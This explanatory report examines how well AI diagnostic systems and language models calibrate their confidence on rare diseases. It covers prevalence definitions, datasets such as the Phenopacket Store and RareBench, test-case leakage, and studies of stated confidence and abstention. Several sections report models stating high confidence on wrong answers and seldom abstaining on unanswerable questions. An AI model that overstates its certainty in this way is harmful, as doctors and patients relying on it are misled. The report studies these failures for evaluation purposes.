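# Do AI diagnostic systems stay calibrated on rare diseases?

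## Rare diseases, calibrated confidence and the option to abstain

An AI diagnostic system takes information about a patient, such as a list of symptoms, a medical record or a photograph, and returns a likely disease or a ranked list of candidates. Many systems also estimate how likely the answer is to be right. These estimates are calibrated if, for example, answers given at 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. Calibration matters because a doctor might order a test after a 90% answer and look elsewhere after a 20% one. It is harder to achieve for rare diseases because developers have few patients from whom a system can learn and few on whom to check it. Doctors also badly need help with these diseases, as patients wait five to eight years on average for an accurate diagnosis, according to *Unifying the odyssey* (Ho, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026).

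### How rare is rare

European Union law treats a disease as rare if it affects no more than 50 in 100,000 people. In the United States, the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 set the limit at fewer than 200,000 patients nationwide. That was 86 per 100,000 people at the time, and population growth had lowered it to 61 per 100,000 by 2017. Other countries' limits range from 5 to 76 per 100,000. The number of rare diseases is also uncertain. Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap*, cite estimates from around 3,500 to more than 8,000, and Ho and colleagues put the total above 10,000.

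Much of what researchers know about how patients are distributed across rare diseases comes from Orphanet, a database run by a 37-country network. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) counted 6,172 rare diseases in the database, about 72% of them genetic. They had usable data on point prevalence (the share of people who have a disease at a given moment) for 3,585 of them. Together, those 3,585 diseases affect between 3.5% and 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people.

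Rare-disease patients follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few diseases have many patients each and a great many have hardly any. About 84.5% of rare diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. The 149 most common, each with between 1 and 5 patients per 10,000 people, account for 77–81% of everyone with a rare disease. Adding the next most common class brings the total to 390 diseases, which cover more than 98% of patients, and the other 3,200 or so diseases share the rest.

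The length of the tail depends on how diseases with no measured prevalence are classified. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues had only published reports of single cases or families for 2,840 of their 3,585 diseases, and they placed all of these in the class below one in a million. The reports came to about 89,000 cases and families, or roughly 31 per disease. That seems a fair reading of so little evidence, but some of these conditions may be underdiagnosed rather than that rare. Among the 745 diseases with a prevalence figure or range, only about 190 fall below one in a million. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* similarly estimates that 84% of the diseases account for under 1% of that country's rare-disease patients, but this is weak corroboration because it starts from the same database.

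Because of this lopsidedness, "rare diseases" can refer to very different things in different evaluations. South Korea, Australia and Taiwan leave the most common class out of their definitions, which excludes about 80% of the patients Europe would count, but even the strictest national limit keeps at least 90% of the diseases. A test that draws rare-disease patients at random will consist almost entirely of people with the few hundred most common of these diseases, while one that draws diseases at random will consist mostly of very rare ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses "ultra-rare" for diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, but some other authors use it only for those below one in a million.

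### Rare among people and rare in the data

Prevalence affects how many of the patients a system flags have the disease. But a model trained on text or images also depends on how often the disease appeared in its training data, which is separate from prevalence. For language models, researchers usually estimate this frequency by counting words, names or documents in the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for a fact to count as long-tail knowledge.

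Diseases that affect few people usually have few papers too, because doctors write about the patients they see. *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification* (Shourick, Wack and Jannot, 2021) counted the papers on 3,128 conditions in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. When a disease with a prevalence below one in a million is compared with one from the less rare classes, the rarer disease has fewer papers about 96% of the time. The best search found no papers for 1,423 of the diseases. Part of this agreement may be circular, because when nobody has measured a disease's prevalence, the number of published cases often serves as the evidence that it is rare. Ardigò and colleagues searched for 5,257 rare diseases other than cancers and found fewer than 1,000 papers for 72% of them and more than 100,000 for just 42. Half of the diseases had papers but no recorded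 clinical trial, and the median disease in that half had 54 papers.

The link between how common a disease is and how much is published about it has exceptions in both directions. Among the conditions in *Annotating and indexing scientific articles with rare diseases*, acute coronavirus infection had the most publications between 2012 and 2022, followed by tuberculosis. Both are catalogued as rare diseases, yet a model trained on medical text has had ample material on each. Neglected tropical diseases, by contrast, are common worldwide but attract little research money, as Shourick and colleagues point out. The link can also be weak within one speciality. Across 35 neurodevelopmental conditions, *Which Neurodevelopmental Disorders Get Researched and Why?* reports a correlation of only 0.34 between prevalence and number of papers, and the rarer conditions had far more papers per patient.

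Researchers disagree about whether language models do worse on rare diseases because few people have them or because little is written about them. Jiang and colleagues found that models did much worse on ultra-rare diseases than on less rare ones. To try to control for how well known a disease is, they compared diseases with similar numbers of patient records in their collection, and about 95% of the gap remained. The gap also remained when they paired diseases one to one, but they had only 13 pairs, and they do not claim to have separated prevalence from exposure. They discuss a rival analysis by Chen and colleagues, which found no decline in performance as diseases became rarer and attributed the differences to how often PubMed mentions a disease. Jiang and colleagues respond that those test cases came from the same published literature that models train on, where the number of cases does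 not track how rare a disease is.

For a program that compares a patient's findings with written disease profiles, the number of past patients matters less than whether an expert has written the profile. These profiles also have gaps. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* that 4,281 of Orphanet's 10,892 entries had recorded clinical findings, compared with 8,363 of 8,669 in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases. They also prompted six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list the main findings of each Orphanet disease. For each disease, they divided the number of findings on both the model's and the experts' lists by the number on either list. The median was below 0.10 for all six models. Newer models have since replaced these, and a finding missing from the experts' list is not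 necessarily wrong, but the overlap was small even for findings that patients with the disease frequently have.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration can only be measured over many answers, because a single patient either has the disease or does not. If a system gives 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If 55 are right, it is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident.

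Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses this check into one number. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group is right 80% of the time, 10 percentage points below its stated confidence, and the second group has no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. Perfect calibration gives 0.

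Discrimination, unlike calibration, depends only on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, not on the confidence values themselves. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. If a system's two right answers have confidence of 90% and 60% and its two wrong answers have 70% and 40%, the right answer has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

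A system can be well calibrated but unable to rank its right answers above its wrong ones, or the reverse. If a system is right on 30% of its cases and gives every answer 30% confidence, its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If another system gives ten answers, with 99% confidence in the only right one and 90% in each of the nine wrong ones, it ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its ECE is about 0.81.

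Jiang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, name diseases from lists of patients' findings. On ultra-rare diseases, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.905, but its ECE was 0.73, against 0.42 on the less rare diseases. Its confidence was therefore usually higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, but a doctor who took its percentages at face value would have overrated nearly all its answers.

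When a system ranks diagnoses well but states the wrong confidence, the problem is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough solved cases, engineers can learn that a stated 90% means, say, 5% in practice and correct the numbers without changing the ranking. For ultra-rare diseases, they don't have enough solved cases to do this.

### Declining to answer

A diagnostic system abstains when it gives no answer, or does not endorse one, and passes the case to a person. In the arrangement that Jiang and colleagues propose, the doctor still sees the ranked list for every patient, and abstaining only withholds the mark of confidence from the first entry. How readily the system abstains is a compromise, since a confident error can lead to needless tests and counselling, and a system that defers nearly everyone is of no use.

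In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases where its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. If a system sees 1,000 patients, answers 200 and gets 150 of those right, its coverage is 20% and its selective accuracy is 75%. Both figures are needed, because a system could reach 100% selective accuracy by answering only one easy case.

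A system's overall accuracy limits how much abstention can help. Suppose a system puts the right disease first for only 40 of the 1,000 patients, and a hospital wants it to answer for 100 of them. Even if its confidence scores pick out all 40 right answers, the other 60 must be wrong, so selective accuracy cannot exceed 40%. With overall accuracy p and coverage c, the ceiling is p/c, capped at 1. Recalibration does not raise it, because better confidence scores do not add right answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B placed the right disease first for 4.3% of ultra-rare patients, so at 10% coverage its ceiling was 43%, despite how well its confidence scores ranked its answers.

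A system also has reason to abstain when the patient's disease is not among its candidates, for example because a classifier has no category for it, since every answer it could give is then wrong. Jiang and colleagues treat deciding whether the list contains a right answer as separate from deciding whether the first candidate is right. In their experiments on other ranking tasks, such as matching scientific claims to abstracts, the gap between the first and second scores was a good predictor of whether the first candidate was right but a poor predictor of whether the list contained a right answer.

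### What an average hides

Suppose a hospital runs a system on 10,000 patients. For the 9,950 with common conditions, it answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. For the other 50, who have rare diseases, it answers with 80% confidence but is right for only five, or 10%.

The common group has no calibration gap. The rare group has a gap of 70 percentage points, but it makes up only 0.5% of the patients, so it adds just 0.005 × 70 = 0.35 points to the overall calibration error, giving a low ECE of 0.0035. Overall accuracy is 89.6%, even though 45 of the 50 patients in the rare group received a wrong diagnosis at 80% confidence.

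The system could look even better calibrated if it also gave its rare answers at 90% confidence, which would put them in the same group as the common ones, and got 8,995 of the 9,950 common cases right instead of 8,955. It would then be right on 9,000 of 10,000 cases, all at 90% confidence, and its ECE would be exactly zero. Slight underconfidence on common diseases would have cancelled an 80-point overconfidence on rare ones.

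Evaluators can address this by scoring the rare patients separately, which gives an ECE of 0.70 in the original example, but this doesn't work when the group is too small. For a disease with two patients in the test set, the observed accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so evaluators can't tell whether a stated confidence of 80% was calibrated for that disease. They have to pool many rare diseases, and the pool can itself be unbalanced. In the collection that Jiang and colleagues used, the less rare group had 1,167 patients with 81 diseases, but 405 of those patients had neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic condition.

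A doctor loses little by consulting a diagnostic system that is inaccurate on rare diseases, as long as its confidence drops along with its accuracy and it abstains on the cases it cannot solve. Evaluating any diagnostic system therefore means checking its accuracy on rare diseases, whether its confidence falls when its accuracy does, and whether it abstains when it should.

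## What the systems are tested on: registries, case reports and fifteen pooled studies

To check whether a system's confidence falls along with its accuracy, evaluators need patients with a confirmed diagnosis of a rare disease. Such patients are scarce, so most evaluations use the same few collections, built from patient registries, published case reports and hospital records.

### Where the cases come from

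Evaluators usually take a disease's rarity from Orphanet. According to Nguengang Wakap and colleagues, Orphanet's staff survey the literature, consult experts and record either a figure or one of six ranges, from under 1 case per million people to over 1 per 1,000. They enter "unknown" if a thorough search finds nothing, and label the remaining diseases "not yet documented".

How these blanks are handled affects the results. Jiang and colleagues tested systems on patients with 780 diseases, of which only 372 had a documented range. They put patients whose disease had no documented range in a separate group. If they had counted these patients as less rare, they would have made up 57% of the less rare group. Language models' accuracy on the less rare group would have been about 19% instead of about 40%, and much of the gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases would have disappeared.

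RAMEDIS, a registry of people with rare metabolic diseases, holds 818 patients with 93 diseases, according to *RDAD*, which describes a diagnostic system tested on some of them. The test set covered 27 diseases, but 157 of its patients had phenylketonuria, and the next most common disease had only 27 patients. A system's score on this set therefore depends heavily on whether the system recognises phenylketonuria.

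The Phenopacket Store draws on published case reports. A phenopacket is a standard file that lists a patient's findings as HPO terms, along with the diagnosis and any genetic variants. *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* (Danis, Bamshad and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 6,668 patients and 475 diseases from 959 publications. The later version that Jiang and colleagues used has 10,374 patients. Curators accept only publications that describe patients individually, and they include only patients with a genetic variant reported as causal. This excludes anyone whose diagnosis rests on symptoms alone. The average record lists about eight findings that were present and twelve that doctors ruled out, but only 4.3% of the findings come with an age of onset, so an evaluator can't reconstruct what a doctor would have known at the first visit. The collection also lacks the diagnoses that doctors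 considered before genetic testing, because case reports seldom mention them.

RareArena is much larger, with nearly 50,000 cases of 4,597 diseases from case summaries in PubMed Central, an open archive of medical papers, according to *DxDirector*. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes its two tasks. The screening task has 49,760 cases, and the text stops before any diagnostic tests. The confirmation task has 22,901 cases, and the text stops just before the final diagnosis. The screening task is closer to a doctor's position early in a case, although the person who wrote the summary already knew the diagnosis. The analysis that found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer, which Jiang and colleagues dispute, used RareArena.

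*RareLens* (2026) uses a larger set of 267,369 cases from published reports, collected by searching PubMed for each disease in Orphanet and keeping at most 100 articles per search. The cap keeps well-known diseases from dominating the collection, but diseases that nobody has written about are still missing.

Other collections mix sources. *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,185 patients with 421 rare diseases. Peking Union Medical College Hospital supplied 1,063 of them, RAMEDIS supplied 624, and the rest came from three smaller public sets, LIRICAL, HMS and MME. It excludes patients with uncertain diagnoses or fewer than three findings, which makes the scoring cleaner but also removes the sparse records that a doctor has to work with at a first appointment. Among 2,000 patients whom Jiang and colleagues sampled from the Phenopacket Store, 217 had only one or two findings.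 *RareAlert* (2026) uses the name RareBench for a different dataset of 158,666 cases, which, unlike most collections, includes patients who do not have a rare disease.

Unlike thin case reports, hospital records can contain too many findings. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. It avoided the hospital's billing codes because more than half of Orphanet's diseases have no direct equivalent there. The search flagged 223 patients, and at least three of four medical students confirmed a rare disease in 145 of them. These patients had an average of 128 findings each, and the best of five open language models put the right disease first for 19% of them. The findings came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay. A confirmed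 mention shows that a patient has the disease but not that it caused the admission, so many of the findings may be unrelated to the disease.

These collections cannot include patients who remain undiagnosed, because an evaluator would have no right answer to score against. Doctors would most want a second opinion on these patients, who are probably harder to diagnose than the ones doctors solved. Most rare diseases are also missing from the collections. The symptom-matching program that Jiang and colleagues built chooses among 8,553 diseases, but their test patients have only 780 of them. The program could fail on all of the other 7,700 or so without changing its measured accuracy.

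### Fifteen studies, pooled

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 15 studies that tested language models on rare-disease diagnosis and reported Recall@1. The studies contributed 19 results on a total of 39,529 cases. The pooled Recall@1 was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%).

The total overstates the number of patients. Four studies contributed two results each, one for a plain language model and one for an enhanced version tested on the same cases, so 10,126 cases count twice. Of these, 3,403 are simulated conversations, not patients. That leaves at most 26,000 patients, and probably fewer, because several studies drew on the same collections.

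The 43.3% is also an average of results ranging from 19% to 82%. Nguyen and colleagues put the I² at 99.6%, which means chance explains almost none of the variation between studies. They treat the pooled figure as a description of past tests, not a forecast for a clinic. Eleven of the 19 results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of test collection mattered more than anything else they examined. Recall@1 was 52.0% across six results on RareBench but 21.7% across two on the Phenopacket Store. About 52.8% of the Phenopacket Store's diseases are "ultra-rare", which they define as below one in a million, compared with about 29.3% of RareBench's. These shares are approximate because they could match only 49% of the Phenopacket Store's diseases to an Orphanet entry.

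Rarity does not explain all of the 30-point gap, because two of the six RareBench results came from enhanced systems, while both Phenopacket Store results came from plain language models. The best plain models scored 32–46% on RareBench and 20–24% on the Phenopacket Store, a smaller but still large gap.

Another collection consists of 302 case reports with almost no disease repeated. Its share of diseases below one in a million, 30%, is almost the same as RareBench's, but plain language models put the right disease first for only 16–20% of its patients. RareBench has nearly four patients per disease, so a model that knows a few of its diseases well can score well overall. The 302 reports also date from after 2022, so the models are less likely to have trained on them. Either difference could explain the lower accuracy, and both suggest that RareBench overstates how well models do. Even a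 single system, DeepRare, which looks up evidence before it answers, had a Recall@1 of 29% on one collection and 73% on another.

In two of the pooled studies, systems were less accurate on cases that differed from their training data. MINT, a small language model with extra training on patients with rare diseases, ranked the correct disease first for 47.6% of patients whose disease appeared in that training and 7.0% of the others. A model that looked up reference material did better on diseases absent from that training, at 13.8%. RareSeek-R1, a larger model, scored 68.4% on records from the institution whose data it was trained on and 39.2% on RareBench.

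Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias. Their rule was strict, since a high rating in any one of seven areas was enough, but 18 of the results were rated high because the test cases might have been in the models' training data. The other result, from the study that used the 302 recent case reports, was rated high because the study was hard to reproduce. No study followed new patients to see whether a system helped doctors reach a diagnosis, and no outside group had repeated any of the results.

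### How test cases leak

Leakage means that a system had access to information about the test cases before the test, and it is hard to avoid with case reports. Suppose a doctor publishes a report on a child with seizures, a cleft palate and a confirmed ultra-rare disease. A curator turns the report into a test record, and a developer trains a language model on medical papers that include the same report. If the model names the right disease when given the child's findings, it may simply be reproducing the report, so its answer is poor evidence that it would recognise the next child with that disease.

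RareSeek-R1's training material included 30,101 published case reports, which its developers found by searching PubMed for Orphanet's disease names, according to *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025). Nguyen and colleagues compare its results with those of other models on the Phenopacket Store, which also consists of published case reports, so RareSeek-R1 may have been trained on some of its test cases. The two other studies they pooled from the Phenopacket Store have the same weakness. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* used 4,917 of its cases, and *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) used 5,213 published case reports. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom tell which reports a model was trained on.

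A symptom-matching program is not trained on such text, but test cases can still leak into it through its disease profiles. If an expert used the report on the child to write the disease's profile, the program compares the child's findings with a list that came partly from the same child.

Jiang and colleagues measured this on the Phenopacket Store with their own matching program, which gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. Each disease profile cites supporting publications for its findings. For 61% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, the publication that described the patient was also cited in the profile of their disease. A single account created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same curator also wrote about 21,800 of the entries that link diseases to findings.

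They removed the overlap in two ways. In the example, suppose the profile cites the child's report and one other paper for seizures, but only the child's report for cleft palate. The lenient method deletes only cleft palate, because nothing else supports it. The strict method deletes both, because the child's report supports both.

| Overlap removed from the disease profile | Recall@1, less rare diseases | Recall@1, ultra-rare diseases |
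|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.4% |
| Findings that only the patient's own publication supports | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Every finding that the patient's own publication supports | 6.1% | 5.2% |

Before any correction, the program looked better on ultra-rare diseases than on less rare ones. An evaluator who accepted that result would have concluded that rarity doesn't matter for this kind of program. The correct figure for ultra-rare diseases probably lies between 5.2% and 25.6%. The strict method deletes real medical knowledge, since a finding is still true if the patient's report mentions it. The lenient method keeps findings that the same curator took from other papers, and for 91% of those findings, the other paper also supplied patients with the same disease. For 30% of ultra-rare patients, the profile's frequency figures are based on exactly as many patients as the collection has for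 that disease, which suggests that the curator calculated them from the test patients.

This overlap may grow. Danis and colleagues report that the Monarch Initiative, which develops the HPO vocabulary, is changing its process to build the disease profiles partly from phenopackets. That should give doctors better profiles, but it would make the Phenopacket Store less suitable for testing programs that use those profiles.

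To estimate the effect using outside data, Jiang and colleagues ran the same program on three groups of patients in RareBench whose records came from unrelated curators. It put the right disease first for 23.0% of the 243 ultra-rare patients, close to the lenient figure. The rate was 19.8% for the 177 patients from RAMEDIS, 53.8% for the 39 from MME and zero for the 27 from HMS. Three of the HMS patients had diseases without any listed findings, which no matching program could have identified, but the program simply failed on the other 24. With only three groups and such different rates, the 23.0% depends heavily on this mix of patients and is a weak guide to how the program would perform at another hospital. Jiang and colleagues left out the LIRICAL patients because those cases come from published reports curated by people close to the profile writers. The program scored 52.0% on these patients,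 about the same as on the Phenopacket Store before any correction, as one would expect if leakage were inflating both results.

Leakage can also change which system appears to be better. Jiang and colleagues picked out the 2,441 patients with ultra-rare diseases for whom no matching finding was based on the patient's own publication. The matching program's accuracy was 25.4% on all patients with ultra-rare diseases but 9.7% on this subset. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, fell only from 22.4% to 19.3%, so it scored higher on the subset. The comparison isn't clean, because these patients' diseases have fewer listed findings, 40 on average against 84 for the rest. And nobody removed the case reports from the language model's training data, so its measured accuracy may be too high.

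### What these cases can show about confidence

The 43.3% does not measure calibration. Nguyen and colleagues collected Recall@1 from each study but no measure of confidence, and their review does not record whether any of the 15 studies measured confidence. At least two, RareBench and MIMIC-RD, did not report it. RareBench gives the share of cases in which the right disease appears among a model's top one, three or ten answers, along with its median rank, and MIMIC-RD gives similar hit rates. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that future studies report results by prevalence, hold out whole diseases, check for leakage and follow new patients, but they do not recommend measuring calibration.

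Adding a confidence score to these tests would help, but a system can look calibrated when it isn't if some test cases were in its training text. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to each of 100 test cases, 40 of which were in its training text. It gets all 40 of those right, and 40 of the other 60. Its accuracy on the test is 80%, which matches its confidence, but on new patients it would be right only about 67% of the time.

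Base rates cause a similar problem, because nearly all the patients in most collections have a rare disease. Suppose a set of findings appears in 100 test patients, 80 of whom have the same rare disease. A system that names the disease at 80% confidence is calibrated on this test. In a general clinic, the same findings might also appear in 400 patients with common conditions, so only 80 of 500, or 16%, would have the rare disease. A system that gave the disease 16% confidence would be calibrated in the clinic but look badly underconfident on the test. Evaluators can only check calibration for the clinic with collections that include patients without rare diseases. RareBench has one such task, with 60 rare-disease patients and 467 others from the Peking hospital, but models choose from a fixed list of 77 diseases.

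The records are also more detailed than a doctor's notes at a first visit, because curators work from reports written after the diagnosis. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, their program's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell from 25.6% to 16.6%, and to 13.9% when they deleted half. A confidence threshold chosen on the complete records would be unreliable for patients with fewer recorded findings.

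Leakage, the lack of common diseases and unusually complete records tend to make confident answers right more often on the test than they would be in a clinic. A system that is well calibrated on these collections may therefore still be overconfident with new patients, and one that is overconfident on them will probably be overconfident in a clinic too. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a calibration error of 0.73 on ultra-rare diseases even on the Phenopacket Store, where the test conditions favoured it.

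## Chatbots asked how sure they are of a medical answer

Jiang and colleagues assessed Qwen2.5-VL-32B's calibration using the confidence the model stated. Asking for a percentage is one of three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. Researchers have tried all three on medical questions, mostly from multiple-choice exams, where the right answer is known and is a single letter.

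### Asking, reading probabilities and counting agreement

The simplest way to get a chatbot's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) told each model to pick the letter of a multiple-choice answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates this rating as text, just as it generates the answer, so nothing forces the rating to match how often the model is right.

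The second way is to read the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. When the reply reaches the answer letter, a developer can read off the probability of "B", which measures how strongly the model favours that letter over the alternatives. This is harder with a free-text diagnosis, because "Turner syndrome" and "monosomy X" are the same condition and split the probability between them. The company that runs the model also has to make the probabilities available, and Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini models for this reason.

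The third way is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies are Turner syndrome, the confidence is 70%. This takes more computation than asking once. It measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%.

### Results on the models of 2024

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, each in its original wording and two paraphrases. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. Omar and colleagues report that average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers, but their full results show a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B, and Qwen2-7B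 was about two points more confident when it was wrong. GPT-4o averaged 64% confidence on right answers and 59% on wrong ones, which is too small a difference to help a doctor decide which answers to check.

Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam and found that the probability a model gave its answer letter predicted whether it was right better than the confidence it stated. Stated confidence was almost always above 80%, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The AUROC for the letter's probability ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1-70B gave its letter a probability of at least 99%, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 59% when the probability was lower. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions they scored, so these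 last two figures somewhat overstate how well the method works.

The probabilities were still too high, especially for small models, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well where a model knew less. Across the nine models, the AUROC rose with accuracy. On Chinese-language exam questions from mainland China, it fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

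Counting how often repeated answers agree has worked less well on multiple-choice questions. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, asked four models each question three times. Agreement had a higher calibration error than the models' stated confidence in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Three repeats may be too few for a fair test, since the share that agree can take only a few values.

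*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of stated confidence, covering 48 models. Between March and December 2024, Naderi and colleagues ran the models on 300 questions from a gastroenterology self-assessment exam. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have trained on them. Every model was overconfident on average, and the best AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.626. OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest calibration error, 0.10, with 82% accuracy and average confidence of 92%. Its AUROC was only 0.576, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and its low calibration error came mostly from being right often.

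### Results on newer models

Newer models are more accurate, but their stated confidence has not improved steadily. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly, with an average confidence of 81%. Its calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for GPT-4o on the same questions.

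OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol was also overconfident. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026) tested it in late September 2026 on four sets of medical questions, and the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 8 to 16 points. It got 237 of 1,373 exam questions wrong, 180 of them with at least 90% confidence. Outside medicine, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-5.6-sol, which had a stated confidence of about 98% and an accuracy of about 82%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one condition of that test and mildly overconfident in the other, so not all current models are this overconfident.

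| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Five specialties, 100% divided among the options | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Gastroenterology, rating from 0 to 10 | 74% | 89% |
| o1-preview | Gastroenterology, rating from 0 to 10 | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | Indian entrance exams | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Exam questions, some unanswerable | 83% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Hard published cases | 82% | 91% |

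GPT-4o was equally accurate in its two tests, but its average confidence differed by 26 points. The tests used different questions and different prompts. Naderi and colleagues suspect that their prompt, which told the models to act as experts, encouraged overconfidence. A confidence threshold that works with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

GPT-6 Sol's confidence was more useful on the hard cases than its average suggests. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested it on 915 cases, each with four possible diagnoses, from reports in ten leading journals. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.77. The model was at least 90% confident on 71% of the cases, and it was right on 91% of those. This is the most encouraging result for deferring uncertain cases to a doctor. But the model only had to recognise the right diagnosis among four. On the same collection, the older o1 was right on 62%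 of cases with the options and 31% without them. The reports were also public before OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol, so it may have scored higher because it had seen them in training.

### Questions that have no right answer

Diagnosing a patient whose disease is missing from a system's list of candidates is like answering an exam question whose right answer has been deleted. Tahermazandarani and colleagues built such questions by replacing the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. The wording may have lowered these rates, because the questions still contained enough information and lacked only the right answer. GPT-5's average confidence still fell from 81% to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer at high confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A user would have caught more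 of GPT-5's errors by checking its stated confidence than by waiting for it to abstain.

GPT-6 Sol did no better at abstaining. The exam set included 162 questions for which "I don't know or cannot answer" was correct, 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. The model chose that option for 8.6% of the 162. It had not been warned that some questions were unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite earlier work in which such a warning raised GPT-4o's abstention rate on these questions from 3.7% to about half. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that offering an explicit option to abstain increased abstention much more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

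Chatbots that are allowed to abstain can still diagnose on too little evidence, or abstain when the evidence is sufficient. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Psych, a test consisting of 1,048 real patient notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note held enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then read the notes with instructions to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most still diagnosed over 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient.

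Presacan and colleagues also showed the models each note one section at a time, as a doctor would learn about the patient. When the first section was not enough and the models had no instructions to ask for more, GPT-5.4 asked in only about a quarter of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. Premature diagnoses were less accurate. Only 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the rates for that group are rough.

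### Difficulty as a stand-in for rarity

None of these medical tests gives separate results for rare diseases. Presacan and colleagues removed rare cases because an unusual history could identify a patient. The good results on exam questions may therefore come entirely from common conditions.

Question difficulty is the closest substitute for rarity. Naderi and colleagues sorted their questions by the share of human test-takers who got them right and looked at the three best and three worst calibrated models. As the questions got harder, the models' accuracy fell but their confidence stayed about the same. A question can be hard without involving a rare disease, but if a model's confidence doesn't fall on harder questions, it probably doesn't fall on rare diseases either.

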